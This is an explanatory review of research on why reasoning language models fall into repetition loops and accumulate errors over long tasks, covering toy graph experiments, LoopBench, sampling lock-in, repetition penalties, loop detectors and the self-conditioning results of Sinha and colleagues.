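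and the minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n for each of the correct steps. The student simply matches how often each step occurs in the training data as a whole. The easy step looks the same everywhere and keeps its full probability, while the n correct steps have to share the rest.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back with probability 0.3, so greedy decoding from the teacher would always move forward. The student also gives moving forward a total of 0.7, but spreads it over five steps at 0.14 each. Going back, at 0.3, is therefore the student's most probable single option, so greedy decoding chooses it every time it returns to the same situation, and never gets out. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause this loop, since each would have a probability of about 0.23 (0.7/3).

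In a language model, a "step" is several tokens long. Pipis and colleagues argue that the result carries over because training on single tokens also trains the model on multi-token steps. But greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five forward steps begin with "So", their probabilities add up at that first token, and the model may start moving forward after all. The calculation therefore shows how a loop can arise but doesn't predict exactly when a real model will enter one.

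To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues adapted a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. A start node leads to a central node, the root, where five separate chains of nodes begin. One of the chains ends at the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections, with random numbers as labels, and has to write a walk from the start to the goal. Once the walk is on a chain, each node has only one way forward, which the model can look up in the list. The root is difficult because choosing the right chain there requires knowing where each one ends.

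The researchers trained a 12-layer network with about 85 million parameters from scratch on two million example walks. At each node, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. In a second version, the walk could also explore, so at the root it took the correct chain with probability 0.5, took a wrong one with probability 0.2, and went back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner would never loop under greedy decoding in either version.

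With chains of four steps, the trained network went back and forth between the start and the root. Its greedy accuracy was 5.48%, although picking a chain at random would succeed 20% of the time. Higher temperatures reduced the looping, but accuracy rose only to about chance in the version without exploration, where the training walks never tried a wrong chain and came back. With exploration, accuracy improved as the temperature rose, but the walks were long, averaging 67.4 nodes at temperature 1, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. They were long because, as calculated above, the network chooses evenly among the five chains, so about four in five of its departures from the root lead to a dead end.

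With chains of only two steps, the same network learned to choose correctly and solved nearly every puzzle, so Pipis and colleagues could test the effect of size separately. They trained networks with 12, 2 and 1 layers on the shorter chains, using a larger set of labels. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network never went back from the root to the start. The two-layer network did so about 10 times per walk on average, and the one-layer network about 53 times. Among the toy experiments, this result is the closest match to the rates for the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families.

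The small networks did even worse than the mathematics predicts. The probability of going back should have stayed at 0.3, but at the root it averaged 0.47 for the two-layer network and 0.75 for the one-layer one. Long loops inflate these averages because they contribute many visits, but the figures are still too high when every walk counts equally, at 0.36 and 0.53. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn a simple and frequent action too strongly before they learn anything subtler, but they haven't tested this.

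Under this explanation, a model loops only if it faces a hard step and an easy, repetitive alternative is common in its training text. Ordinary instruction data contains fewer such repetitive steps than reasoning traces do, which could be why the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math barely looped. Two other instruction-tuned models looped noticeably, though less than the reasoning models from the same families.

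### Choosing the same dead end again

The second trace needs another explanation, because the model did move forward but made the same mistake each time. Pipis and colleagues reproduced something similar with a different set of training walks on the same graph. Each walk took one of the five chains at random, with equal probability, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. The network no longer had to identify the correct chain in advance, because it could keep trying chains until it found the right one.

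A perfect learner would give each chain a probability of 0.2 at the root. A trained network is always slightly off, and might give one chain 0.21. These errors are correlated over time, so the chain that was slightly ahead on the first visit is usually still ahead on the second, and greedy decoding follows it to the same dead end. If the errors changed at random between visits, greedy decoding would try different chains and soon find the goal.

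With greedy decoding, accuracy was 44.43%. A network that never changed its choice would have been right 20% of the time, so this one sometimes switched. At the positive temperatures that Pipis and colleagues tested, accuracy was about 99%, because a little randomness is enough to overcome a difference of 0.01. At high temperature, the walks were about as long as the teacher's.

A small change to the training data also removed the loops. Pipis and colleagues made the training walks less likely to enter a chain they had already tried than an untried one, by a margin of 0.1. Greedy accuracy rose to 100%, and the network never visited a chain twice, because the margin was larger than the network's errors. The equivalent for a reasoning model would be training traces in which a contradiction is clearly more likely to be followed by a different approach than by a repeat of the old one.

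The toy matches the second trace only loosely. In the toy, all five choices were equally good, whereas QwQ-32B strongly preferred the correct repair. In 50 samples at temperature 0.7, QwQ-32B escaped the contradiction every time, while the student escaped it 19 times. Pipis and colleagues therefore built a version of the toy that combines the two problems. Its graph has ten chains, and the teacher chooses the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125.

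At first the student can't tell the ten chains apart. After it follows a wrong one to the end, it can distinguish that chain from the others because the chain now appears in the walk. The student's best prediction gives this chain its true probability of 0.125 and divides the remaining 0.875 among the other nine, at about 0.097 each, so the known dead end becomes the most probable choice. In this experiment, greedy walks entered their most-visited chain almost 17 times on average. Accuracy was 15.0% with greedy decoding and 79.8% at temperature 1.

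*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers some evidence that this looping occurs in real models beyond a single trace. It examines failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems and counts a loop when the model repeatedly resumes from a point it has already identified as wrong. A substantial share of these attempts looped under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, and larger models looped less. The analysis excludes successful attempts, so it is weak evidence of how common looping is overall.

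### Growing confidence

Once either kind of loop starts, it tends to strengthen. In both OpenThinker3 traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Xu and colleagues had found the same effect with repeated sentences in an ordinary language model.

At first, the networks trained on the graph tended to become less likely to go back to the start over successive visits to the root if their training walks had no exploration. With exploration, the probability stayed roughly level. Pipis and colleagues then replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only bounced between the start and the root. After this change, the probability of another bounce climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. In the version without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the average number of bounces rose from 6.16 to 33.52 and accuracy fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

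Such a small amount of data can have this effect because a long run of bounces is strong evidence that the walk is a looping one. In a normal training walk, each bounce from the start to the root and straight back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Five bounces in a row have a probability of about 0.0004, but they are certain in a looping walk. Even if only one walk in a thousand is a looping one, a walk that has bounced five times has about a 71% chance of being one, and after six bounces the chance is 92%. Another bounce is then the right prediction. Pretraining text also contains some long repetitions, which could have the same effect.

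Confidence seems to prolong loops more than it causes them. When Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the experiment with five equally good chains, they needed a 1% share of such walks to produce the effect. Results at positive temperatures barely changed, because sampling usually broke the repetition before confidence could build up.

### How much the toy graph can explain

The graph experiments show that loops don't require an earlier mistake. When a walk first reaches the root, it contains no errors, yet the network may already be more likely to go back than to continue. Chiang and Chen, by contrast, traced GPT-2's loops to errors in the preceding text. Both explanations can be true, and QwQ-32B's failure in the final loop of the second trace suggests that confused earlier text makes the problem worse.

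The same mechanisms are much harder to demonstrate in real traces. On the graph, one can list every possible step and read off its probability. In a mathematical argument, the same step can be worded in countless ways, so Pipis and colleagues had to sample continuations and rely on GPT-5 to judge them. They did this at three points in two traces, both from one small model. The results fit the proposed mechanisms, though they acknowledge that several factors probably act at once in a real model.

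They also retrained the affected networks after Taehyun Kim pointed out that the original training had not masked the filler tokens used to make sequences equally long. Retraining changed some details, including how much the networks overestimate the probability of going back and how strongly confidence grows in the experiment with equally good chains. The main conclusions stayed the same, and the error did not affect the tests on AIME problems.

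### What temperature repairs

Raising the temperature makes most loops disappear in the AIME tests, but the OpenThinker3 models still write much longer responses than QwQ-32B. The graph suggests an explanation. When the model's error is a slight preference among good options, a little randomness corrects it with almost no extra tokens. If the model instead gives the correct step far too little probability, randomness gets it out of the loop, but it then generates many tokens on wrong steps before it happens to choose the right one. Most loops on hard problems probably involve both kinds of error.

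Sampling at a nonzero temperature can also fail to break a loop if the repeated token already has a probability close to 1, because a random draw will almost always pick that token. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company's account of work on its own and other small models, describes significant looping even at a temperature of 0.67.

The same work reduces looping by finding the first token of the first repetition and training the model to prefer other plausible tokens at that position only. The share of looping responses fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Test scores rose, although the training contained no new mathematics. Before this training, higher temperatures had improved the LFM model's scores. Afterwards, both models scored best close to greedy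 decoding and got worse near temperature 1. This suggests that, at least in these two models, much of the apparent benefit of a high temperature came from avoiding loops, and the randomness itself lowered scores somewhat. These are the developer's own measurements.

Training on more reasoning traces is not enough to stop looping. Liquid AI reports in *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* that a model with 1.2 billion parameters looped on 15.74% of test prompts before supervised training on such traces and 14.98% after it. The rate dropped to 4.32% after the developers trained the model to prefer good responses over looping ones, and to 0.36% after reinforcement learning that penalised repetition early on. Reinforcement learning doesn't always help, since the two Phi-4 models looped at nearly equal rates.

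*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) proposes another targeted penalty. The method collects repeated passages from a model's own responses and lowers the probability of each passage only after the text that led to it. The model can still repeat a formula elsewhere, which partly addresses Xu and colleagues' objection to penalising all repetition.

All these methods discourage looping without making the hard step easier. Pipis and colleagues would prefer to make that step easier to learn, for instance by finding where the student predicts a teacher's traces badly and adding short hints there, but they haven't tried this yet. Liquid AI's experience gives some support to their view that the loops have an underlying cause that these methods don't address. After one round of its training, other tokens sometimes started loops, and the developers had to repeat the training.

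## What happens inside a model as it enters a loop

The graph experiments explain how a loop could arise, but they use tiny networks. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues recorded the internal values of several full-sized reasoning models as the models began to loop. To get enough loops to study, they built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause looping.

GPT-5 wrote the problems, 100 each of seven kinds. Three kinds require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division, and Newton's method, which finds a root by repeatedly improving a guess. The others are the Tower of Hanoi, circles of truth-tellers and liars, paths through a grid with obstacles, and puzzles about people deducing hidden numbers. The model is instructed to write out every step.

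A numerical loop is a repeating string of digits. Duan and colleagues count a loop when the length of the repeating unit in tokens, multiplied by the number of times it occurs in a row, exceeds 500. At one digit per token, a six-digit pattern would have to occur 84 times in a row. A statement loop is a sentence or block of sentences that keeps recurring. The table shows how often each type occurred on LoopBench. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the commercial models ran at their default settings.

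| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.14% | 37.14% | 56.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.00% | 36.00% | 50.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% | 27.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.76% | 0.57% | 25.33% |
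| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.00% | 1.28% | 12.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.00% | 0.29% | 5.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.43% | 0.29% | 4.71% |

Among these models, all from 2025 or earlier, numerical loops were about as common in ordinary models as in reasoning models, while statement loops occurred mostly in open reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped slightly less with thinking on than with it off.

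The problems themselves may cause some of the loops. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal places of √99980001, which is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer is 700 zeros, which could itself count as a numerical loop. The sample grid problem has no solution, because it forbids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the goal. Each move changes that sum by 1, so no path can get past a sum of 2. In the sample deduction puzzle, each person sees the other numbers in their row and knows that the row adds up to 50, so they could work out their own number, yet they claim for 35 rounds not to know it. A model that keeps running into contradictions here is reasoning correctly. In one Qwen3-8B trace, the model writes that there seems to be no solution, then concludes that it must have made a mistake because the problem is stated to have one. It isn't clear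 how many of the 700 problems have such faults.

### Whether larger models loop less

Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size, but Pipis and colleagues found that on AIME, larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family. Separating the two types of loop resolves much of the conflict. In the table, statement loops become rarer with size in both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, but numerical loops do not. A larger model is more likely to find the next step in a contest problem, but that ability helps little with a long string of digits.

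Decoding also affects how often models loop. The AIME comparison used greedy decoding. When Duan and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1, the total looping rate on LoopBench was 92.07% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 66.85% for the 32B version. They also tested 30 AIME problems. At temperature 0.6, the 7B, 14B and 32B models looped on two, three and two of these problems, which is too few to show a trend.

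Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 3.86%, but numerical loops fell only to 14.86%. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 19.71% at temperature 0.1 to 38.86% at 1.0.

### From an impasse to a fixed cycle

A statement loop typically begins at an impasse, where the model has neither solved the problem nor given up. It then writes more and more sentences that open with words such as "But", "Wait" or "Alternatively". Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping traces with 50 normal ones and found that the frequency of these words, and the model's attention to earlier instances of them, peaked just before the repetition started. They conclude that this attention drives the loop, but the comparison can't establish that, because a hard problem could cause both the hesitation and the loop. Liquid AI found that the first repetition in loops from its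 own small model most often began with the token "the" (11.39%). "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together made up about 8%.

Next, the model starts to repeat ideas, at first in different words. To detect this, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal values over each sentence, then sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 groups with similar values. Any trace of more than 200 sentences must return to some group, so the warning sign is a regular cycle through the same few groups. In the examples they present, this cycle begins well before any sentence recurs word for word. Most sentences in the cycle are expressions of doubt, such as a plan to reread the problem.

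When verbatim repetition begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token collapses. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. In a loop it drops almost to zero.

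The internal values also become nearly identical from one round to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the values at the same word in successive rounds and found that their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, rose to nearly 1. Simple classifiers could use the internal values to tell looping passages from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy. Both results are unsurprising, since almost the same recent text should produce almost the same values, and neither explains why the loop began.

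Attention may be one reason a loop continues. The models attend mainly to the first few tokens of the context and to the most recent ones, a pattern that Duan and colleagues call V-shaped. Once the recent text is repetitive, most of what the model attends to favours more repetition. But the same pattern occurs in normal writing, so it can't start a loop on its own. A proper test would be to change the attention and see whether the loop ends. *LoopGuard* (2026) proposes a similar method for repairing loops, which alters the stored attention data while the model is writing.

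### Why random sampling may not break the cycle

When entropy collapses, nucleus sampling can make a loop mathematically impossible to leave. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the top token once that token's probability reaches 0.9. If this happens at every position in a repeated passage, the loop is locked, meaning the model has no chance of leaving it, whereas sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance.

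Lowering the temperature makes locking easier. If the system applies a temperature of 0.7 before nucleus sampling, a token with an original probability of 0.823 is enough to exclude all other tokens.

Chen and Wang fed repeated passages to eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model and the text. None did under unrestricted sampling. Duan and colleagues kept p at 0.9 even at temperature 1.0, which may be one reason so many numerical loops persisted at that temperature.

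A model that has started repeating itself can still stop before the loop becomes fixed. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined what R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote on AIME 2025 after it had begun repeating itself. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the later passages were repetition, compared with only 14% at temperature 0.6.

### Changing the model to test for a cause

The strongest causal evidence comes from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, in which researchers at EdgeRunner AI altered individual parts of Google's Gemma 4 models. These models loop when writing long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then repeated "Volans" for the other 41.

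Reversing the output of a single neuron in that model stopped the loops on the prompts the researchers had used to choose the neuron. Similar edits across all four models reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses, on prompts and random seeds the researchers had set aside. The researchers changed only the selected parts, so those parts must influence looping. They may not be special, though, because in one model, and in the smallest one when it reasoned first, the chosen edits did not clearly outperform random edits of the same size.

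The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about inferring causes from internal signals. In the smallest model, the signal for the repeated token was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but edits worked best in layers 10 and 12.

### Predicting a loop before it starts

A correlation can still be useful as an alarm. Duan and colleagues use a classifier to give each sentence a score x for how much the model's internal values resemble those of a loop. One high score means little, so they add up the scores with a standard method for detecting gradual changes, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

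Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The reference value r is the average score in normal traces. Scores above r raise the running total S and scores below r lower it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold h for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is 0.2, h is 1, and the rule requires three sentences:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
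| Score x | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The isolated high score at sentence 2 does not trigger the alarm. The total passes 1 at sentence 4 and stays above it, so the alarm goes off at sentence 6.

In tests on eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. Without the requirement that S stay high for several sentences, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

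The false alarms are surprisingly frequent, given that Duan and colleagues set h above the highest total they had seen in a separate set of normal traces. The threshold evidently does not carry over well to new traces. The detector also looks more practical than it is because half the test traces were loops. If 5 traces in 100 loop, a detector that catches 74% of loops and misfires on 24% of normal traces will raise about 4 correct alarms and 23 false ones.

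When the alarm goes off, the system can insert an instruction to conclude and give the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88% of looping cases when the system intervened early, compared with 80% when the system waited for the repetition to appear. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right. A false alarm would cut off reasoning that was not heading into a loop.

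### Loops in deployed systems

Commercial models still looped in 2026, though the public evidence is mostly user reports. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a thread on the forum for the programming tool Cursor, a user described Claude Opus 4.6 repeating the word "are" for about 1,000 tokens during a long session. Someone replied that this was a known issue, also seen with DeepSeek and Codex models, and advised stopping and rerunning the request.

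In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user estimates that 3% to 5% of the responses they received to logic and programming problems ran to the token limit. In one example, the model used 15,356 tokens on reasoning and kept testing its solution on one whole number after another, starting with 67,108,863. Because the number changes each time, a program that looks only for exact repetition could miss the loop.

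*Model endless repeating the same statement*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, describes looping in gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The user saw the problem with three different hosting companies, so a fault in one company's software is unlikely to be the cause. Such reports show that loops happen but not how often, since few people post about a model that works.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports on his blog that temperature settings have no effect on the later models Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

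### Penalising repetition

The simplest repair is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, before the system picks the next one. If the penalty has a fixed maximum, a strong enough loop can continue despite it. Chen and Wang calculate that subtracting 2 from a token's score raises the locking point under nucleus sampling from a probability of 0.90 to 0.985. After 200 repetitions, the median probability of the repeated token was above 0.998 in ten of their eleven models.

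A frequency penalty grows each time a token recurs, so it can eventually break such a loop, but it also penalises necessary repetition. Xie and colleagues report that a frequency penalty cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 90.8% to 43.8%. A presence penalty is milder because it applies only once to any token already used. It left MATH-500 accuracy at 89.8% and raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 37.9% to 41.7%.

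Code degrades for the same reason. Researchers at EdgeRunner AI found that, with a repetition penalty of 1.30, one Gemma 4 model stopped writing the correct Rust command "writeln!" and invented "writable!" instead. In 22 of 30 attempts at the program, the code got steadily worse until the output reached the maximum length. A penalty of 1.15 did not cause these problems.

DRY ("don't repeat yourself") penalises repeated sequences instead of single tokens. Many people use it when they run models on their own computers. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, but to protect formatting, matches stop at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. This makes DRY less effective in text full of such marks, such as lists and data records, where loops are especially common. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B never looped on prompts for ordinary prose under default settings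 but looped on 21% of prompts for structured text.

With DRY's default settings, the largest possible penalty on a loop whose longest stretch between marks is g tokens is

0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3)

for g of 3 or more. This is about 4.3 when g is 6 and 13.1 when g is 8. The difference proved decisive, as 61% of locked passages with a g of 6 stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with a g of 8. DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

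Chen and Wang's alternative counts how many times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, regardless of the marks they contain, and increases the penalty exponentially with that count. When it replaced DRY's rule, it preserved accuracy on the mathematics problems, and only 1 of 1,800 structured responses looped to the length limit, but lists written under it contained fewer new items.

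### Cutting off the repetition

Another approach lets the model write normally and removes the repetition once it appears. Xie and colleagues divide the trace at blank lines and count a passage as repetition if it is almost identical to an earlier one. By this definition, more than 55% of the tokens that three small R1 distillations wrote on GPQA Diamond under greedy decoding were repetition.

Comparing every passage with all earlier ones would be too slow during generation, so WordSaladChopper uses a classifier that reads the model's internal values at each blank line. When the classifier flags two passages in a row as repetitive, the system cuts the text and prompts the model to finish within a fixed length limit. The classifier's success shows only that the internal values contain information about whether the model is repeating itself. The paper calls the models "self-aware" of their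 loops, but nothing in the experiment suggests that a model can use this information to stop.

Under greedy decoding, the method shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses on GPQA Diamond from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 44.95% to 42.42%. At temperature 0.6, where there is less repetition to remove, it saved about 14% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. When Xie and colleagues cut the text without adding the prompt to finish, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.76% to 78.24%. With the prompt, it returned to 89.69%. Some responses started looping again even after the cut.

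### Training the loop away

Liquid AI's Antidoom method steers a model away from the token that starts a loop. To build the training data, a program finds a passage that repeats at least four times and collects up to 20 plausible alternatives to the token that started the loop from the model's own predictions. Training then raises the probability of these alternatives while keeping the rest of the vocabulary close to its old values.

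The developers have to limit how often common words such as "Wait" and "So" appear as the token to avoid, because suppressing these words too strongly damages reasoning. They also stop training early, when an alternative has become more probable than the original token in only 35% of the examples. By then, the share of responses that loop has typically fallen from 20–30% to 1–2%. Longer training tends to make the model worse and often creates new loops.

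Better decoding and neuron edits cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. When EdgeRunner AI's researchers let their edited models write longer responses, the edits still worked in the two smaller models. In the two larger ones, many of the remaining failures were of a different kind, in which the model spent thousands of tokens correcting and rephrasing a fact it could not recall, without settling on an answer.

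## A running sum, and how one error leads to the next

A trace can go wrong without repeating itself. If each step has a small chance of error, a long enough trace will probably contain an error, and later steps may depend on it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how soon this happens on a simple task that is hard only because it is long.

The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The experimenters then name one word at a time, and the model replies with the running total. Suppose the list gives 88 for "alarm", −31 for "coach", −64 for "doubt" and −32 for "cable". The correct replies, in order, are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

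Sinha and colleagues separate planning, which is choosing the steps, from execution, which is carrying them out. Here the experimenters supply the plan by naming the words in order, and the list contains all the knowledge the model needs, so only execution is left to the model. Sinha and colleagues suspect that when reasoning models failed on long puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, they had the right procedure but made errors carrying it out. Other researchers had taken those failures as a sign that the models can't really reason.

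Step accuracy is the share of steps in which the model updates the total correctly, even if the previous total was already wrong. If the model replies 88, 67, 3 and −29, only the step to 67 is an error, because the next two subtractions, 67 − 64 = 3 and 3 − 32 = −29, are correct. Step accuracy is 75%, although three of the four totals are wrong. Horizon length is the number of steps at which the share of error-free runs falls below a set level, usually 50%.

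### From step accuracy to horizon length

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets H steps in a row right with probability p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

pᴴ = s

H · ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
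|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is close to 0.693 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can run about ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% does this, but it looks negligible on a test of single steps. Short tests can therefore suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing quickly, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

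The formula assumes that step accuracy stays the same, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error spoils the run. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only to derive the formula, and theory alone can't settle whether they hold. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives an exponential loss of reliability in any single unbroken trace, but only by assuming that each step loses a fixed share of the useful information.

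### Accuracy falls during the run

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to reply with only the total, without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word, but fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its horizon would have been 69 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% would produce a horizon of 15, but that is too low to match the nearly perfect start. Accuracy per turn actually fell as the runs went on, which breaks the formula's first assumption.

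The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost without error over long runs, so neither operation was the problem on its own. When the experimenters supplied each number directly, so that the model only had to add it to its total, accuracy fell slowly, and much less than in the full task. The trouble seems to come from keeping a total while also looking up numbers.

Some of the errors were format errors. Sinha and colleagues put these at around a tenth of samples and call them a minor factor, but they may matter more than that, because an error rate below 5% per turn is enough to produce a 15-turn horizon. Qwen3-8B had a higher rate of format errors because it did its working inside the answer field, which the rules forbade. The growing length of the conversation or the errors it contained could also explain the decline.

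To separate the effects of length and errors, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format and chose what share of them to make wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier reply is correct, length must be responsible. Any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong replies rises can't be due to length, because the conversation is equally long each time.

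Both effects appeared. Scale helped with length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But the same models became less accurate as the experimenters planted more wrong replies, so scale did not help with errors. This effect of earlier errors is called self-conditioning. It is related to exposure bias and acts through whole answers.

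Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals gives the model examples of bad arithmetic, and larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern they find. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results for model size.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) suggests that it makes little difference whether a planted error is one the model would have made itself. It planted randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions, and more than 75% of the models' own wrong answers then repeated a mistake already in the context. If a question has three wrong options and one of them is in the context, a model that errs at random would repeat it in a third of its wrong answers. The models also became more susceptible as the number of mistaken turns grew.

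### Why reasoning helped across turns

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same regardless of how many earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, which may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in the preceding text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn with little of its earlier reasoning. In the traces the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier totals. Presumably they added up the words again, so the wrong totals never entered the calculation.

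Other experiments in the paper give some support to the idea that deleting old traces helps. For a model that replied without reasoning, hiding all but the most recent turns improved performance considerably. This works because each new total depends only on the last one and the new word, so it wouldn't suit a task in which an early detail matters later. In another test, the researchers prompted Gemma 3 models to reason and gave them a history that included written working, some of it faulty. These models still self-conditioned, but they lacked the Qwen3 models' training in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting old traces.

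Telling the models to check their previous total first was less successful. The Gemma models did better in early turns, then ran out of context sooner because of the extra text. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Reasoning gives less protection when a whole failed attempt is in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and found that failed attempts pulled new solutions towards similar errors. The effect was strongest in small open models, but the most capable models also got worse. Labelling an attempt as incorrect did not remove the effect. When GPT-OSS-20B had to improve repeatedly on its own previous attempt, its performance got worse from round to round.

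Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled it. These estimates are rough because the researchers searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake when it doesn't know what else to try.

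### Many steps in a single turn

Giving a model all the words at once and asking for the final sum is a closer parallel to a reasoning trace, which is also one long turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. The table gives the results for four commercial reasoning models, with the constant step accuracy that the formula would require for each.

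| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Step accuracy implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These implied figures are only a rough guide, because the formula doesn't account for a reasoning model's ability to catch and correct a slip. Sinha and colleagues set a limit of 32,000 tokens per turn for reasoning models. If that limit applied to GPT-5, the model had fewer than 15 tokens per word on its longest list, so its working must have been terse.

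The experimenters ran each commercial model only 20 to 50 times. With 20 attempts, a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, so the order of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's lead is too large to be chance. All four models date from 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to what their successors can do.

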